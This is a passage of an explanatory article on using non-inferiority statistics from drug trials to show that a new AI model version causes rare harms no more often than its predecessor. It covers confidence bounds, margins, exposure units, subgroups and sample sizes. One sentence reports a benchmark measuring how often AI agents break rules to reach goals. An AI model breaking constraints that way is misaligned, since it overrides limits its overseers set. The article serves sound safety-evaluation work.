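# Showing statistically that a new AI version is no worse than its predecessor when harms are rare

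## What a claim of "no worse than before" asserts

Companies that run AI systems replace them often, and each time they claim, explicitly or implicitly, that the new version will not do serious harm more often than its predecessor. If the harm is common, the developer can check this by running both versions for a while and counting the harms. But if the harm occurs once in a million uses, the counts are so small that chance obscures most real differences, and a version that causes harm twice as often can easily look the same as the old one. Medical statisticians faced a similar problem decades ago in trials comparing a new drug with an existing one, and they developed much of the method that applies here.

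The predecessor's good record does not automatically apply to its successor. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on which conclusions test results can support, treats a model update as a reason to re-examine earlier conclusions. Testers can often keep their task definitions and scoring procedures, but they need new evidence for claims about the system's outputs once the system has changed materially.

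In a hypothetical example, a chat assistant holds 50 million conversations a week and gives seriously dangerous medical advice about once per million conversations, or about 50 times a week. The developer has a new version that does better on nearly everything else and wants to claim that it is no worse on dangerous medical advice.

Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could occur, measured here in conversations (for a car it would be miles, and for a drug, patients). The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, which for the predecessor is one per million conversations. The rate ratio is the new version's harm rate divided by the predecessor's. A ratio of 1 means the rate is unchanged, while a ratio of 2 means it has doubled, which for this assistant is another 50 dangerous answers a week, or about 2,600 a year.

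Literally, "no worse" means that the ratio of the new version's harm rate to the old version's is 1 or less. A developer can only show a weaker claim from data, and how much weaker depends on the number of harms observed.

### Rare harms as random counts

Suppose the developer watches 10 million conversations with the predecessor and, generously, that reviewers catch every harm. At a rate of one per million, they should expect 10 harms. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which holds when every conversation has the same tiny chance of harm, independently of the others. If the expected number of harms is μ, the harm rate times the exposure, then the probability of seeing exactly k harms is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. With μ = 10, the chance of seeing exactly 10 is about 13%, and the chance of seeing between 7 and 13 is about 73%. Even if the system has not changed, roughly one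 in seven sets of 10 million conversations will contain 14 or more harms.

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, μ, which is about 32% of μ when μ is 10 and 10% when μ is 100. So precision depends on the number of harms and hardly at all on the number of harmless conversations. If ten million conversations are expected to contain ten harms, they amount to about ten data points for this purpose. In real use, counts often vary more than the Poisson model predicts because harms can arrive in clumps. For example, a news story about a drug may send thousands of people to the assistant with the same question on the same day.

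If the new version also has 10 million conversations and produces 14 harms against the predecessor's 10, the estimated rate ratio is 1.4. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the 24 harms would be equally likely to come from either one, and 14 or more would come from the new version about 27% of the time. This is well above the conventional 5% threshold, so the increase is not statistically significant.

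But the data fit a doubling of the risk about as well as they fit no change. If the new version were twice as dangerous, each harm would have a two-thirds probability of coming from it, and by the same calculation it would account for 14 or fewer of the 24 harms about 25% of the time.

A one-sided 95% upper confidence bound comes from a method that, over many repetitions, gives a value above the true ratio at least 95% of the time, or close to it. For Poisson counts of 10 and 14 from equal exposure, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/10 + 1/14), or 0.41. The upper bound is 1.4 × e^(1.645 × 0.41), or about 2.8, where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The matching lower bound is about 0.7. An exact calculation from the coin-toss argument puts the upper bound slightly above 3. *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons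 in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, sets a stricter standard, a 2.5% chance of a false conclusion, which raises the approximate upper bound to 3.2. Under any of these bounds, the new version could have twice the old one's rate of harm, or it could be a good deal safer.

### Three release rules

What the developer should do with 10 and 14 depends on the rule for deciding on a model upgrade. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) separates three such rules, all of which can look like "we checked, and it's no worse" in a release note.

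Under the point-estimate rule, the developer releases the new version if the estimated ratio is below a margin. The margin is the largest increase in harm that still counts as "no worse", and the developer fixes it before seeing the data. Choosing the margin is a hard question in itself. If we use a doubling for now, an estimate of 1.4 passes because it is below 2. The rule's weakness is that it ignores uncertainty. A version that exactly doubles the harm rate will pass about half the time, however much data the developer collects.

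Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the new version unless the data show a significant increase, meaning that the lower bound on the ratio is above 1. Here the lower bound is 0.7, so the developer again releases the new version. Zhang and colleagues define the rule even more leniently, so that only significant evidence of harm beyond the margin blocks a release.

Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer releases the new version only if the upper bound is below the margin, so that the data rule out an increase as large as the margin. Here the upper bound is 2.8 and the margin is 2, so the developer cannot release the new version, at least not before collecting more data.

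Having less data makes one of the last two rules easier to pass and the other harder. Fewer harms mean a larger standard error, which moves both bounds away from the estimate. The lower bound falls further below 1, so the no-detected-harm rule is easier to pass, while the upper bound rises past the margin. The table keeps the estimated ratio at 1.4 and changes only the exposure.

| Conversations per version | Harms, old and new | Lower and upper 95% bounds | No-detected-harm rule | Non-inferiority rule, margin 2 |
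|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 and 7 | 0.5 and 3.7 | Release | Hold |
| 10 million | 10 and 14 | 0.7 and 2.8 | Release | Hold |
| 100 million | 100 and 140 | 1.1 and 1.7 | Hold | Release |

A version that is twice as dangerous as its predecessor passes the no-detected-harm rule close to half the time when each version is tested on 10 million conversations, and about 98% of the time when each is tested on 1 million. A developer who wanted to release it would therefore have a reason to use as few conversations as possible.

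The two rules limit different mistakes. A statistical test starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and limits the chance of rejecting it when it is true, which is a type I error. Failing to reject it when it is false is a type II error. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the null hypothesis is that the new version is safe, so the 5% limit applies to false alarms about safe versions. Releasing a harmful version is a type II error, which the rule does not limit. Under the non-inferiority rule, the null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least the margin, so the 5% limit applies to releasing a version that bad, which is the mistake that hurts users.

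The remaining mistake under the non-inferiority rule is to hold back an acceptable version. Power is the probability that an acceptable version passes, and it is often very low when harms are rare. With a margin of 2, a new version exactly as safe as its predecessor would pass less than half the time after 10 million conversations on each side, and only about 4% of the time after 1 million. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation, gives the conventions for drug trials as a type I error of 5% or less and a type II error of 10% to 20%, which means power of 80% to 90%. Reaching that power would take far more conversations than the example has. Low power delays good versions, but the delay falls first on the developer, who can raise the power by collecting more data.

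Zhang and colleagues work through an example that uses a quality score instead of a harm count. A new model's score has fallen by 0.20, more than the tolerated 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. This model would be released about 56% of the time under their no-detected-harm rule, but less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority rule. Their simulations show the same pattern.

Medical researchers have long confused the two rules. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the stated sample size calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. When it found no significant difference, they concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval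 included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* calls it "inappropriate" to infer non-inferiority from a non-significant difference.

Software companies use both rules, sometimes together. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides on changes to its app after showing the old and new versions to random groups of users. "Guardrail" metrics get a non-inferiority test with a margin, and "deterioration" metrics get a test for significant worsening. In the paper's example, podcast listening time is a guardrail, while the share of users whose app crashes gets only the deterioration test. That test alone may be enough for common events, but it would be nearly useless for a one-in-a-million harm. Spotify also runs the deterioration test on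 every guardrail metric, which would catch a case like the last row of the table, where the increase is clear but within the margin.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies something like the non-inferiority rule to updates of AI systems that analyse experiments. An updated system can be used only when the upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is at or below a preset level. This rule compares the new version with a fixed ceiling rather than with its predecessor, but it still places the burden of proof on the new version.

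### What drug trials set out to show

Non-inferiority testing arose because doctors usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo when an existing treatment prevents death or lasting injury. They compare the new drug with the existing one instead. The new drug can be worth having even if it is no more effective, because it may cost less, cause fewer side effects or be easier to take. The question is then whether it gives up too much effectiveness in exchange. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that such studies were once called clinical equivalence trials. That name was misleading because the trials aim only to rule out that the new drug is unacceptably worse, and it may turn out to be better.

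In a superiority test, investigators assume that the new drug is no better than its comparator and look for evidence against that assumption. In a non-inferiority test, they start by assuming that the drug is worse by at least the margin. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, remark that this null hypothesis seems backwards, because it contains a difference, while the hypothesis investigators hope to support looks like the "null" one. The result of a non-inferiority trial also depends directly on the margin, whereas the difference investigators hope to find in a superiority trial is used to set the sample size but not in the formal analysis.

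The non-inferiority margin can be wide enough that a "non-inferior" product is clearly less effective than the existing one. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025) works through an HIV prevention trial in which the existing drug, an injection, prevents about 93% of infections. A common criterion is that the new product must keep at least half of the existing drug's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, which here means preventing at least 73% of infections. A product at that threshold would allow almost four times as many infections as the injection does. There may be good reasons to accept it, such as that some people cannot get the injection or will not take it.

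Most of this work concerns whether drugs are effective. The FDA guidance expressly does not cover the use of non-inferiority designs to evaluate safety. EMA does include it, and defines non-inferior safety as the absence of an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction, which is nearly the chat assistant's problem. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) describes a trial designed to rule out that the painkiller celecoxib raises the rate of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 33% or more compared with another painkiller, naproxen. The design called for 508 such events, whereas the assistant's developer has 24. Fleming also points out that with 1,000 events, the same trial could show celecoxib to be non-inferior and also significantly worse than naproxen, as in the last row of the table. A developer whose new version passes such a test can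 report that it is "not unacceptably worse", but reporting it as "at least as safe" would overstate the result.

Careless work usually blurs the contrast between two groups. This makes success less likely in a superiority trial but can make it more likely in a non-inferiority trial, which should worry anyone who relies on a developer's own figures. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial so badly randomised that each group contains half the patients on each drug. It would very probably "demonstrate" non-inferiority, whatever the drugs did. A milder form of this problem could affect the chat assistant: if its logs credited a quarter of each version's conversations to the other version, a true doubling of harm would show up as a ratio of 1.4.

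A developer who allows no increase at all is still setting a margin, which is 1. The upper bound on the ratio would then have to fall below 1, which would turn the non-inferiority test into a superiority test. A new version exactly as safe as its predecessor would pass about 5% of the time, however much data the developer collected. Proving that the two rates are exactly equal would take an infinite sample, as Schumi and Wittes note. Any finite count is compatible with a range of ratios around the estimate. Suppose each version ran for a billion conversations, which would take up all of the assistant's traffic for 40 weeks, and each produced exactly 1,000 harms. The upper bound on the ratio would still be about 1.08, so the data would not rule out about four more dangerous answers a week.

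## Choosing the harm, the comparison and the margin

Before seeing any results, a developer who wants to claim "no worse" has to state which harm it means, how it will count that harm, and how large an increase would be too much, since no finite amount of data can rule out every increase. Once it knows that the old version produced 10 harms and the new one 14, it can usually find some definition, unit or margin under which the new version passes. EMA strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards, because a sponsor would struggle to convince anyone that the results had not prompted the change.

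### What counts as a harm

"Seriously dangerous medical advice" is too vague a category to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated answers to users in mental distress agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The chat assistant's developer needs to define which outcomes count as harm and who judges them. It might count an answer as a harm if at least two of three doctors, without knowing which version wrote it, judge that following it would probably lead to death, hospital treatment or lasting injury.

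False alarms matter more as the harm gets rarer. Suppose 10 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and reviewers flag all 10 but also wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 100,000. They would flag about 110 conversations, of which about 100 are harmless. If the new version doubled the number of harmful conversations, the total flagged would rise only to about 120, a ratio of 1.09. So the developer needs a second, stricter check on every flagged conversation.

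Definitions also change over time. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because it keeps refining its written guides to what counts as a bad answer. The assistant's developer should have the same judges grade both versions under the same definition, rather than compare this month's count with last year's.

Harms need to be classed by severity, since a new version can do harm less often but more gravely. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) scores AI agents on how often they break a rule in pursuit of a goal and on how severe the violations are. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate and the lowest severity. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate, but GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest severity.

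Merging classes of harm gives a larger count and a more precise ratio, but the most common class then dominates the result. Lim's *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)* describes a set of trials that the FDA required after earlier studies had linked these asthma drugs to deaths and hospital admissions. The trials compared a steroid inhaler alone with one that also contained a long-acting beta agonist, a drug that keeps the airways open. They counted admissions, intubations and deaths together. Nearly all the events were admissions, with only five intubations and deaths in total. The trials therefore give good evidence about admissions but very little about deaths, which were the gravest concern.

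### Per conversation, per user or per task

Between 1990 and 2000, air travel in the United Kingdom caused 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres and car travel caused 3.1, which makes flying look about 60 times safer. Per journey, flying was about three times as dangerous, with 117 deaths per billion journeys compared with 40 for driving. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because flights are much longer than car trips.

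AI versions can differ in the same way, because people use a better system more and bring it harder problems. Suppose the assistant has 20 million weekly users, who have 50 million conversations a week, 1 million of them medical. After the upgrade, the same users have 75 million conversations a week, 2 million of them medical, and dangerous answers rise from 50 to 60 a week.

| Unit of exposure | Old version | New version | Rate ratio |
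|---|---|---|---|
| Million conversations | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Million weekly users | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Million medical conversations | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |

The new version is safer per conversation, and even safer per medical question, but its users receive dangerous advice more often than before. The opposite can also happen. If the new version settled a question in one conversation instead of two, its harm rate could rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per million conversations while falling from 2.0 to 1.5 per million questions settled.

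The right unit depends on the claim. A claim that the new version answers medical questions at least as safely as the old one needs a rate per medical conversation, with the same mix of questions for both versions. A claim that users are at no greater risk needs a rate per user, which includes any additional harm from heavier use of the new version. A developer that plans to make both claims should test both rates.

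The choice of unit also affects how large a problem appears. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. Gizmodo converted these shares into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. These are situations in which a bad answer could do harm, and most of them may have gone well. For some harms, a single message is also too short a unit. OpenAI notes in a post on context in sensitive conversations that some risks become clear only over time, from signals spread across several messages.

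The developer also has to say which use the claim covers, such as which languages and countries, and whether it includes other companies' apps that run on the same model. The claim must name a comparator too. For comparisons of risk, EMA prefers the best treatment available. For the assistant, that would normally be the version people use now, with all its filters on. The choice of comparator can greatly change the size of the result. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesired answers about mental health by 65% in real use, compared with that August's GPT-5. Clinicians found a 39% reduction when they compared the update with the older GPT-4o on a set of difficult conversations.

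### Relative and absolute margins

A relative margin limits the rate ratio, and an absolute margin limits the number of extra harms. For the assistant, a relative margin of 1.5 allows the rate of dangerous answers to rise from 1 to just under 1.5 per million conversations, or about 25 more a week. For a milder harm that occurs once in 5,000 conversations, or 10,000 times a week, the same margin would allow about 5,000 more.

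An absolute margin of 25 extra harms a week has the opposite problem. For the milder harm, it would require ruling out an increase as small as 0.25%, which is infeasible. For a harm that now happens once every two weeks, it would permit a fiftyfold increase.

Some AI papers have borrowed their margins from medicine, but these can be far too wide for rare harms. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends a margin of 2 percentage points by noting that three clinical trials used margins roughly 2 to 6 times as wide. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable for common outcomes, but for the assistant it would allow a million more dangerous answers a week. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) allows a loss of 0.05 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. It takes this margin from the range used in studies of diagnostic tests, a convention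 that is little help in deciding how much harm users should accept.

Relative margins have a further weakness when nobody knows the predecessor's rate precisely. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (2019) considers trials in which the existing treatment's risk differs from the forecast. If the planners expect a risk of 5% and set the margin at a risk ratio of 2, they intend to accept a risk of up to 10% from the new treatment. If the existing treatment's risk is actually 10%, the same margin allows 20%. One remedy in the paper is to lower the ratio by a rule fixed in advance, in this case to 1.65.

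The assistant's developer could get a similar effect by requiring both a ratio below 1.5 and fewer than 25 extra harms a week. If the predecessor's true rate proved to be 2 per million, the ratio limit alone would allow just under 50 extra harms a week, but the limit of 25 would keep the ratio below 1.25.

### Groups that the average hides

Suppose the old version of the assistant gives 50 dangerous answers a week, 45 to adults asking about themselves and 5 to parents asking about a small child. The new version gives 30 and 15. The total has fallen by 10%, but the number of dangerous answers about small children has tripled.

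Zhang and colleagues construct a similar case with quality scores for eight groups of users or tasks. A full upgrade raises the average score by 0.115, but one group's score falls by 0.06, six times the tolerated loss. They propose setting a separate margin for each group in advance and releasing the new version only if every group passes.

Requiring the new version to pass a test in every group does not call for a stricter error rate within each group, as multiple tests often do. If the new version is unacceptably worse for some group, it can be released only by passing that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the requirement reduces power. If an acceptable version has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem when they trained small networks to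 recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a group. With 35 to 37 test images per digit, every upgrade failed, including one that had improved average accuracy.

The asthma trials show how hard this is even with thousands of patients. Among patients aged 12 to 17 in the three completed adult and adolescent trials, Lim reports that eight on the combined inhaler had a serious event, against nine on the steroid alone. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, which is close to a rate ratio here, ran from 0.36 to 2.4, so the data could not exclude a doubling. Children aged 4 to 11 had their own trial, with about half as many patients as each adult trial and a margin of 2.7 instead of 2.0. The upper bound was 2.28, so the inhaler passed, but it would have failed under the adult margin.

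A developer therefore has to choose a few groups for which it has reason to fear a different result, such as children or speakers of languages with little training data. If a group is too small to test, the developer could keep the old version for that group. Alternatively, it could set a wider margin for the group and say so publicly, which is better than relying on the average across all users. Different harms also need separate margins, because otherwise a fall in bad drug advice could cancel out a rise in bad advice about suicide.

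### How drug regulators derive a margin

Regulators use two steps to choose the margin when testing a drug's effectiveness. They first estimate M1, the whole effect that the existing drug has over a placebo. A new drug that falls short of the existing one by more than M1 may be worse than a placebo. They then choose M2, the largest part of that effect that patients could acceptably lose, which usually serves as the margin.

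The FDA's review of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, shows how M1 and M2 are set. Earlier placebo trials had found that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA used the more cautious 2.1 as M1. It then judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which gave an M2 of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

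The reasoning depends on the constancy assumption that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Death rates among untreated patients had been falling, so streptokinase would probably save fewer lives per hundred patients than before. If its true benefit had shrunk to 1 point, a drug no better than a placebo could have met the margin of 1.05.

For later drugs of this type, the FDA switched to risk ratios, which had been steadier. Alteplase cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the placebo risk. To preserve half of that reduction, tenecteplase had to keep the risk below 0.89 of the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives a margin of 1.14 for the ratio of the risk with tenecteplase to the risk with alteplase. The upper bound in the trial was 1.104, which is within the margin.

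M1 comes from data, but M2 is a judgement. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called M2 subjective and often poorly understood, and argued that beating M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. The FDA kept M2, arguing that patients who could have had an effective drug should not lose most of its benefit. But it concedes that large heart trials rarely insist on keeping more than half of the benefit, partly because stricter trials would be too big to run. EMA objects to letting feasibility set the margin. If no affordable trial can rule out a loss that matters, it wants the sponsor to admit this instead of choosing a margin the trial can meet.

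### When there is no placebo

When a company can compare a software feature with its absence, it can measure an equivalent of M1. In *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, a post from the clothing company Stitch Fix, Nettiksimmons advises never setting the margin larger than the gain the current version showed over having no feature, because a "non-inferior" replacement could otherwise be worthless.

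This does not carry over well to the chat assistant. Without an assistant there are no dangerous answers from one, so the baseline for this harm is zero. A useful baseline would have to count injuries among people who instead searched the web, asked a relative, saw a doctor or did nothing. The developer probably has no randomised data on that. Even if it did, last year's comparison could be out of date, because people's alternatives change quickly, for example when a competitor releases a new model.

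M1 makes more sense for a safeguard within the system. Suppose the predecessor would give 20 dangerous answers per million conversations with its medical filter off, and gives 1 with it on. A replacement filter should keep most of that effect. Drug regulators' habit of requiring half the effect to be kept would be a poor standard here, because keeping half of a twentyfold reduction, on the logarithmic scale, would allow about 4.5 dangerous answers per million, or more than 170 extra a week. EMA says, as a general point, that a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable.

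So for most AI upgrades, only the M2 kind of judgement remains, which is how much extra harm is acceptable. For safety comparisons, EMA asks for a clinically justified margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk. The developer would have to justify 25 more dangerous answers a week, or 1,300 a year, as acceptable in themselves.

A margin is too wide if it would be unacceptable to find that the new version is definitely worse, but by less than the margin. This check comes from European guidance that Nettiksimmons quotes. For example, a developer should not choose a margin of 1.5 if it would be embarrassed to announce that its new model gives dangerous medical advice 30% more often than the old one and was released as planned.

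The constancy assumption matters less when both versions run side by side, because the comparison no longer relies on old trials. It still matters for interpreting the margin, because a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to 25 extra harms a week only if the predecessor's harm rate and the amount of use stay the same.

### Trading a rare harm for other benefits

Suppose the new version gives 25 more dangerous answers a week but also tells 200 more people with heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance. Holding it back because of the dangerous answers would probably lead to more deaths. The FDA accepts this kind of reasoning for drugs, and allows a wider margin (M2) if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other important advantage. It is stricter about the margin when the outcome is irreversible, such as death.

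The asthma trials had a trade-off of this kind. By Lim's figures for the three adult and adolescent trials, 116 patients on the combined inhaler had a serious event, compared with 105 on the steroid alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. But fewer patients on the combined inhaler had an asthma attack that needed treatment such as steroid tablets (1,727, compared with 2,009). The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combined inhalers.

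That trade was relatively easy to accept, because the patients who faced the risk also got the benefit, and the trials had measured both. With a chat assistant, the benefit may go to programmers who get better code while the harm falls on someone who took the wrong dose. The developer can also measure a gain in coding precisely within days, but can estimate the change in the rare harm only within wide bounds. And since nearly every new version is better at something, allowing a wider margin in exchange for benefits would widen it at nearly every release, and the permitted increases in harm would compound.

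The EMA does not let sponsors use assumed advantages to justify a wider margin at the planning stage. It wants them to specify the advantage in advance, demonstrate it in the trial, and then weigh it against any loss. This approach suits AI developers better than the FDA's because it separates the claim that a new version is no more harmful from the claim that its benefits justify releasing it. A version that fails the harm margin might still be worth releasing, but the developer would have to say that it had accepted a possible increase in dangerous advice, and could not call the version "no worse".

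The developer should not make these choices alone, because it gains from a release and its users bear the harm. The EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives on the margin, especially when clinical evidence is sparse. For the assistant, the developer could consult doctors and people who rely on it for health questions, and involve a regulator where one has authority. The asthma trials went beyond consultation. Lim notes that the competing manufacturers shared a single committee to decide which events counted, so no company ruled on the harms of its own product.

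## Calculating how much use must be observed

Once the developer has chosen the harm, the unit and the margin, it can calculate in advance how many conversations the comparison needs. The simplest calculation is for a test that the new version passes only if it causes no harm.

### Tests that allow no harms

Suppose the new version causes harm with probability p in each conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance of n conversations without harm is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n conversations without harm would have a 5% chance. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After three million conversations without harm, the bound is about one per million.

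Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge doctors to remember this rule when they read about a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a given complication can rule out only a risk above about 3%. Engineers use the same reasoning to approve mechanical and electrical parts, and well-known estimates of how many miles a driverless car would have to cover are based on it.

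The assistant's predecessor would itself rarely pass such a test. At one harm per million conversations, it would cause three harms on average in 3 million conversations, and its chance of causing none is e^(−3), or 5%. An equally safe new version would also have a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. A version would need to be about 13 times safer than its predecessor to have an 80% chance of passing.

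*Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* (2023) notes that the chance of passing a test depends mainly on how far a product's true reliability exceeds the target. Zero-failure tests therefore suit products built to be much more reliable than the target requires. A claim of "no worse" sets the target at the predecessor's own harm rate, and most new versions that meet it will do so by a small margin.

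A developer could also get around the test by repeating it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies the method to systems that sort cases into two classes, notes that testers would need a well-defined process to follow after a failure. If the assistant's developer drew 3 million new conversations after each failure, a version with one harm per million conversations would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

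The 3/n rule is also awkward for comparing versions, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If both versions run for 3 million conversations without harm, each has an upper bound of one per million, but the ratio between their rates could be anything. The same paper warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose the developer watches for ten kinds of harm in 3 million conversations and sees none. The ten bounds add up to ten per million, but applying the rule to all ten harms together gives a bound of one per million.

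### Allowing a few harms

A better test can be passed even if some harms occur. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes plans that specify the number of trials, n, and the most failures allowed, c. The tester first names an acceptable level of reliability and a lower, unacceptable one. The plan must then limit both the producer's risk that a good product fails and the consumer's risk that a bad one passes.

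Suppose the developer knows that the predecessor causes one harm per million conversations, and sets the margin at 2. It could run the new version for about 9.7 million conversations and release it if it causes 12 or fewer harms. A version that causes two harms per million would pass about 5% of the time, and one as safe as the predecessor would pass about 82% of the time. The zero-failure plan for the same margin needs only 1.5 million conversations, but it would reject 78% of equally safe versions.

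### The number of harms needed to compare two versions

Usually the developer does not know the predecessor's rate exactly and has to count harms from both versions. If the predecessor is expected to produce D harms, a new version with the same exposure is expected to produce rD, where r is the true rate ratio. By the same rule as for the counts of 10 and 14, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/D + 1/(rD)), or √((1 + 1/r)/D).

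To pass a non-inferiority test with margin M, the estimate has to fall below M by z_α standard errors on the logarithmic scale. But the estimate also varies by chance around the true ratio. For an acceptable version to pass with the desired probability, the true ratio has to lie a further z_β standard errors below the margin. The distance from r to M on this scale is ln(M/r), so the developer needs ln(M/r) = (z_α + z_β) × √((1 + 1/r)/D). Solving for D gives:

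D = (1 + 1/r)(z_α + z_β)² / (ln(M/r))²

The factor (1 + 1/r) accounts for the random variation in both counts. z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. The denominator has the largest effect on the number of harms needed. When the margin is close to 1, halving the permitted increase halves ln M and so roughly quadruples that number. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (Tang, 2017) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when events are independent.

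The table applies the formula to the case where the new version is exactly as safe as its predecessor (r = 1) and each version gets half of the assistant's traffic.

| Margin | Total harms, both versions | Conversations per version | Weeks of all traffic | Highest estimated ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,720 | 1.36 billion | 54 | 1.03 |
| 1.25 | 497 | 248 million | 10 | 1.08 |
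| 1.5 | 150 | 75 million | 3 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 52 | 26 million | 1 | 1.27 |

Even with 50 million conversations a week, ruling out a 10% increase would take a year. Ruling out a 5% increase would require observing about 10,400 harms over four years, by which time the developer would have replaced the new version many times. A smaller service with 500,000 conversations a week and the same harm rate would need two years to rule out a doubling and 19 years to rule out a 25% increase. If the developer used the stricter standard of many drug trials, with a 2.5% chance of error and 90% power, these harm counts and times would all rise by 70%.

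A margin of 2 keeps the wait short, but with 52 harms expected if the two versions are equally safe, a new version that is 50% more dangerous than its predecessor would still pass about 30% of the time. Fleming gives a similar example from antibiotic trials, where companies wanted a margin of 15 percentage points in the cure rate because it required only 300 patients. If the existing drug cured 80% of patients and the new one 70%, the new drug would have an 18% chance of passing, even though it left 50% more patients uncured.

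With an absolute margin, the developer might want to rule out an extra 0.5 harms per million conversations, which is 25 a week. By a simplified version of Tang's formula for differences in rates, this takes about 49 million conversations per version if the predecessor's rate is one per million, and 99 million if it is two per million. A more frequent harm requires more conversations because its count varies more by chance, whereas with a relative margin it requires fewer.

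### An exact test for small counts

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when harms are few. An exact test extends the coin-toss argument to any margin M. If exposure is equal and the true ratio is M, each harm has a probability of M/(1 + M) of coming from the new version. The new version passes if, were the true ratio M, there would be at most a 5% chance of its share of the harms being as low as observed or lower.

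With the 24 harms in the earlier example, the new version passes only if at most 11 came from it, so it fails with 14. With 52 harms the limit is 28, and an equally safe version would stay within it about 76% of the time. This is below the planned 80%, partly because harms come in whole numbers and a limit of 29 would push the error above 5%. For at least 80% power, the developer would need to wait for 58 harms and allow up to 32 from the new version.

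Under the exact test, a new version also cannot pass until a minimum number of harms have occurred. With a margin of 2, the minimum is three, and a version can pass at three only if the predecessor caused all of them. With two harms, even the best result, in which the predecessor caused both, would have an 11% chance of occurring if the new version were twice as dangerous.

### What reduces the amount of use needed

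The test requires much less data if the new version is safer than its predecessor. With a margin of 1.25, the total falls from 497 harms to 126 if the new version causes 20% fewer harms, and to 33 if it causes half as many. At half the rate, the assistant's developer would need 22 million conversations per version, or about six days of use. Fleming calls it a myth that strict margins always require huge trials. In his antibiotic example, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 672 patients if the two drugs are equally good, but 374 if the new one cures 3 points more.

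If the new version is slightly worse than the old one, the comparison takes longer. At a true ratio of 1.1, still well within the margin of 1.25, it would take about 1,520 harms and 29 weeks. A developer who planned for a 20% improvement but got a version exactly as safe as the old one would have only a 37% chance of passing. Overestimating the improvement does not raise the risk of releasing an unacceptable version, but it could waste several weeks on a test that was unlikely to succeed.

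If the developer already knows the predecessor's rate, it has to estimate only the new version's. With a margin of 1.25, it would then need roughly 110 million conversations with the new version, compared with 248 million with each version if both rates were unknown. The assistant's developer could estimate the predecessor's average rate to within about 4% from a year of complete counts, which would contain about 2,600 harms, but that average would reflect last year's questions and reviewers. If the rate has since fallen by 10% for reasons unrelated to the new version, the new version will look about 10% better relative to its predecessor than it should, which is a large error when the margin is only 25%.

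The developer could instead keep most of the current traffic on the predecessor. If the new version received 10% of conversations, the comparison would need about 138 million conversations with it, compared with 248 million under an equal split. Fewer users would use the untested version, but the comparison would take 28 weeks instead of 10.

### What increases it

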